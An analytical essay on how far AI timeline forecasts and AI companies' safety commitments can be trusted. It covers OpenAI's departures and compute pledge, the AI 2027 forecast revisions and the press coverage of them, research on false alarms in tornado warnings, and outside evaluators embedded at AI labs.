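Jan Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Three days earlier his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, had announced his departure in a much warmer message, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

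Outsiders soon had a reason to discount any friendly farewell from departing OpenAI staff. Vox reported that the company had asked people who were leaving to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI dropped the rule. Daniel Kokotajlo had left that spring because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he had refused to sign. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his job at OpenAI had also limited what he could say in public about the future of AI.

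In July 2024, with the promised computing power still missing, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment. On 1 August he replied on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI had originally promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The new version might involve more computing power, since the company had grown, but it was also easier to meet because routine safety tests on a new chatbot could count towards it.

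People who had built their plans on voluntary commitments lost confidence in them for wider reasons. *Have we already lost? Part 1: The plan in 2024* (2026) describes the plan as understood by its author, who had helped propose such commitments. Companies would say in advance which dangerous abilities would make them stop, and the pauses would give AI systems time to do much of the alignment research. The sequel, *Have we already lost? Part 2: Reasons for doom*, concludes that commitments companies make on their own "seem unlikely to hold". Most companies had written weaker policies than Anthropic's, xAI had plausibly broken its policy already, and Anthropic had substantially loosened its own.

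This case rests on safety policies and leaves out OpenAI's computing pledge, which would have strengthened it. A company that stops development can lose its lead over rivals, whereas OpenAI had chosen to give up a fifth of one year's computing power and could plan for it. Anthropic at least changed its policy in public, which is more honest than quietly refusing a team's requests, but anyone who had relied on the old policy still lost its protection.

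Any effect on the general public is hard to find. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, although Leike's criticism fell between the two surveys. Edelman, a public relations firm, found that Americans' trust in AI companies had fallen from 50% to 35% over five years, but it published that result in early 2024, before he left. Neither survey measured whether people believed the dates that companies announce. The documented damage is among people who follow the companies closely.

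### A delay in the headlines

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that *AI 2027* had pushed back its dates, though it had broken no promise. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and the Guardian's was almost the same. The Examiner article also quoted Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neuroscience and a prominent critic, who had called the scenario a "work of fiction".

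The AI Futures Project replied that these and other reports contained substantial errors. Besides comparing the old mode with new medians, some implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo dates that came from Eli Lifland's settings, which the group's website displayed by default. To show what had really changed, the group published both men's median dates for AGI going back years:

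| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The 2018 figure is a rough reconstruction from a forecast Kokotajlo made on Metaculus. Even so, his date moved earlier by about four decades and then later by about three and a half years, and only the second change made headlines around the world.

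An error about Kokotajlo's forecast kept circulating after it had been corrected. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that he had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. By then, he and his colleagues had moved their forecasts earlier twice. They subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and the AI Futures Project had indeed said earlier that it would do so.

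The authors deserve part of the blame, and they accept some of it. They admit they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and they changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings after the articles appeared. They also put a year in the title. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this would lose them credibility once 2027 came, though he didn't tell them so beforehand. Kokotajlo has since said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like", another title the team considered, would have been better.

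MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives its author's personal views, predicted in April 2025 that readers would probably look back on the AI 2027 scenario and find it too fast. A story built by choosing the most plausible next step each time leaves out wars, new laws and scandals, because each is unlikely on its own. Such events can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. The author wished the scenario had warned of this more visibly.

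### Back to 2027

When the group returned to 2027 in November, Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt scared, sad and angry. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026) presented the revision as a reversal. But it was more careful than much of the January coverage, reporting that METR had only guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and that Anthropic had removed supporting evidence from the public version.

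Other forecasters disagreed about how much to change their views. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) shifted strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, because AI was speeding up that research much more than he had expected. He shifted only moderately towards believing that full automation would then set off an intelligence explosion. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided that people were changing their minds too quickly. He points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings are not evidence about whether AI will get stuck afterwards for lack of data from other fields.

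Mowshowitz again complained that forecasters should have changed their minds earlier, and described many of the November revisions as people "fixing their failure to update previously". He asked what anyone had expected a report from inside Anthropic to say. He also thought some people were now going too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and wants plans that still work if it takes longer.

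His complaint assumes that forecasters should have believed the companies' own reports of acceleration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a large speed-up, and thinks a company would report one 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. The company's report should raise her estimate only to 39%. If METR would report a large speed-up 80% of the time when it is real and 20% when it isn't, METR's report should raise her estimate to 72%. Because she distrusts the company, it is rational for her to make most of her revision in November.

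Such distrust can make forecasters slow to recognise when a company is telling the truth. Dario Amodei's missed prediction about code gave Lifland and colleagues one reason for distrust, but it doesn't excuse everything in their record. In August, they said that better modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they had to explain a speed-up that was very unlikely even under their most aggressive forecast.

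In the November post, Lifland and colleagues also wrote that it was incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier AI, because companies were not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. A reader who opposes a pause may suspect that they started from this conclusion and fitted their forecasts to it. Their long record of published medians partly counters that suspicion, since in 2025 the group moved its dates later, even though this weakened the case for urgency.

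### The dispute over false alarms

Some people who fear extinction from AI have worried since at least 2023 that early warnings would backfire. If politicians risked their reputations on a danger that seemed close and five peaceful years followed, they might refuse to listen again just as the danger became acute. The journalist Kevin Roose has described "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates", as new systems keep appearing without the world ending. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed Plan A, which would slow AI down. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that one critic asked why people had not learned from what failed to happen before.

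Most of the predicted dates that have passed, including Elon Musk's, were for the arrival of advanced AI, and few were for a catastrophe. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gave no date for a disaster, and asking for precautions is different from predicting what will happen without them. But listeners may not distinguish failed predictions of AI's arrival from warnings about its dangers, and a person who has heard "AGI by 2025" from a company may discount a warning from its critics.

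The reply is that warnings are useless if people wait for certainty before giving them. If a precaution costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at any risk above 5%, but someone who warns at exactly that level will raise a false alarm 19 times out of 20. A successful precaution can also make the warning look mistaken. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug" in computers that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

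How much a warning that doesn't come true should count against the person who gave it depends on the probability she stated. The table imagines a listener who starts out trusting two forecasters equally. One gives the stated risk and the other always gives 1%. The figures are the trust the listener should have left in the first forecaster if no disaster follows:

| Stated risk | After one warning | After five independent warnings |
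|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 26% |
| 50% | 34% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | About 0.001% |

Defenders of early warnings point out that giving a 20% chance to something that doesn't happen is barely a mistake. But this defense is less convincing by the fifth time, and it works only for people who published the 20% beforehand, not just a headline with a year in it.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, would avoid the problem by talking about dates less. In *Enough about AI timelines, we already know what we need to*, she argues that most small changes in a forecast don't matter to anyone with a robust plan. Her own plan fits this argument, because she wants an indefinite pause whether superintelligence is two years away or ten. A government deciding how much to spend on a pause has more reason to care about dates, since a precaution that is inexpensive if the danger is a year away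 can be very expensive if it has to last for thirty.

### Evidence from tornadoes and hurricanes

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so researchers can test whether people stop listening. The evidence is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms went with 12 to 29% more deaths.

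JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a more reassuring result in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). In their survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. Most respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter likewise found little sign that South Carolina residents ignored evacuation orders in 1996 because an earlier hurricane had missed them.

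The first study deserves a good deal of weight because deaths are a better measure than survey answers, although places with many false alarms may differ in ways the economists couldn't measure. Its result supports the worry that false alarms make people ignore later warnings, but the effect was limited, since far more people would have died if residents had stopped believing the warnings altogether. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that people trusted the weather service less not only when they thought it gave false alarms, but also when they thought it missed tornadoes.

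People under a tornado warning can usually see a storm, and they often hear later that it hit another town. Similarly, if AI in 2028 is visibly doing things that seemed impossible in 2025, people will probably see a missed date for superintelligence as a near miss. If progress has stalled, a later date in the title of *AI 2027* would not have saved its authors much embarrassment. However, weather services issue thousands of warnings under fixed rules, while warnings about AI come from many people with different definitions and motives, so one careless forecaster can more easily damage the reputation of the rest.

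Weather research also supports including probabilities in warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They report that slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference, but giving the probability of frost made people follow the advice more and decide better. A forecaster who adds "20%" to a warning may therefore keep more trust than one who waits until she is surer.

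### Dates that other people can check

A published probability still needs a test that settles whether the event happened. For example, Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. A Redwood Research author expects this prediction to be clearly false by the middle of that year, but he can't tell how large a failure that would be, because some of the company's statements suggest a probability above 50% and others suggest less confidence.

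Public grading helps if the grader accounts for how confident each forecast was. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September and counted one success, the olympiad gold medal. One of the four failures is Altman's statement that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, though he wrote only that they "may". The site also selects the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. Counting hits and misses gives a low score to someone who gave each of five events a 20% chance and saw one happen, even though one in five is the rate she predicted.

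Sceptics should also grade their own predictions. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a combative 2025 post against very short timelines, includes a correction added in 2026: "It looks like I was wrong!" Such corrections take little effort, but few people make them where readers of the original will see them.

Betting money discourages exaggeration, but the terms of a bet can obscure what each side believes. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 2030. Although the stakes resemble even odds on the end of the world, they also match a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who could earn that much elsewhere might take Yudkowsky's side while seeing no chance of disaster. People can also refuse to bet. In 2024 Marcus offered to bet Musk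 $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Musk didn't accept.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues invited readers to argue against their scenario and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. A rival scenario with dates is more useful than a complaint that the first is too fast, because both scenarios can later be graded in the same way.

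### Evaluators inside the companies

None of these practices helps when the evidence is secret. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

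The first results show that such access is useful but limited. METR's findings led forecasters to revise forecasts that months of company statements had not changed, but Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking much of the evidence. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the rest of the evidence.

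METR has less power over AI companies than American bank examiners have over banks. Both keep most of their findings from the public, but examiners can inspect a bank without its permission, and the regulators they work for can order it to change. METR needs a company's permission and can't order changes, and a company that dislikes its conclusions can end the arrangement.

Even a delay in publishing results can matter when AI is improving quickly. If the extra speed that AI gives programmers doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed in August, a measurement of it published three months late is already about a third too low. Companies could limit the error by letting evaluators publish a headline result at once and argue about the details afterwards.

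They could also make inside knowledge testable without giving away secrets. Anthropic showed METR its own forecasts of how a future model would perform. If METR kept those forecasts sealed until the model's release and then published them, outsiders could see for the first time how well the people closest to the technology predict its performance.
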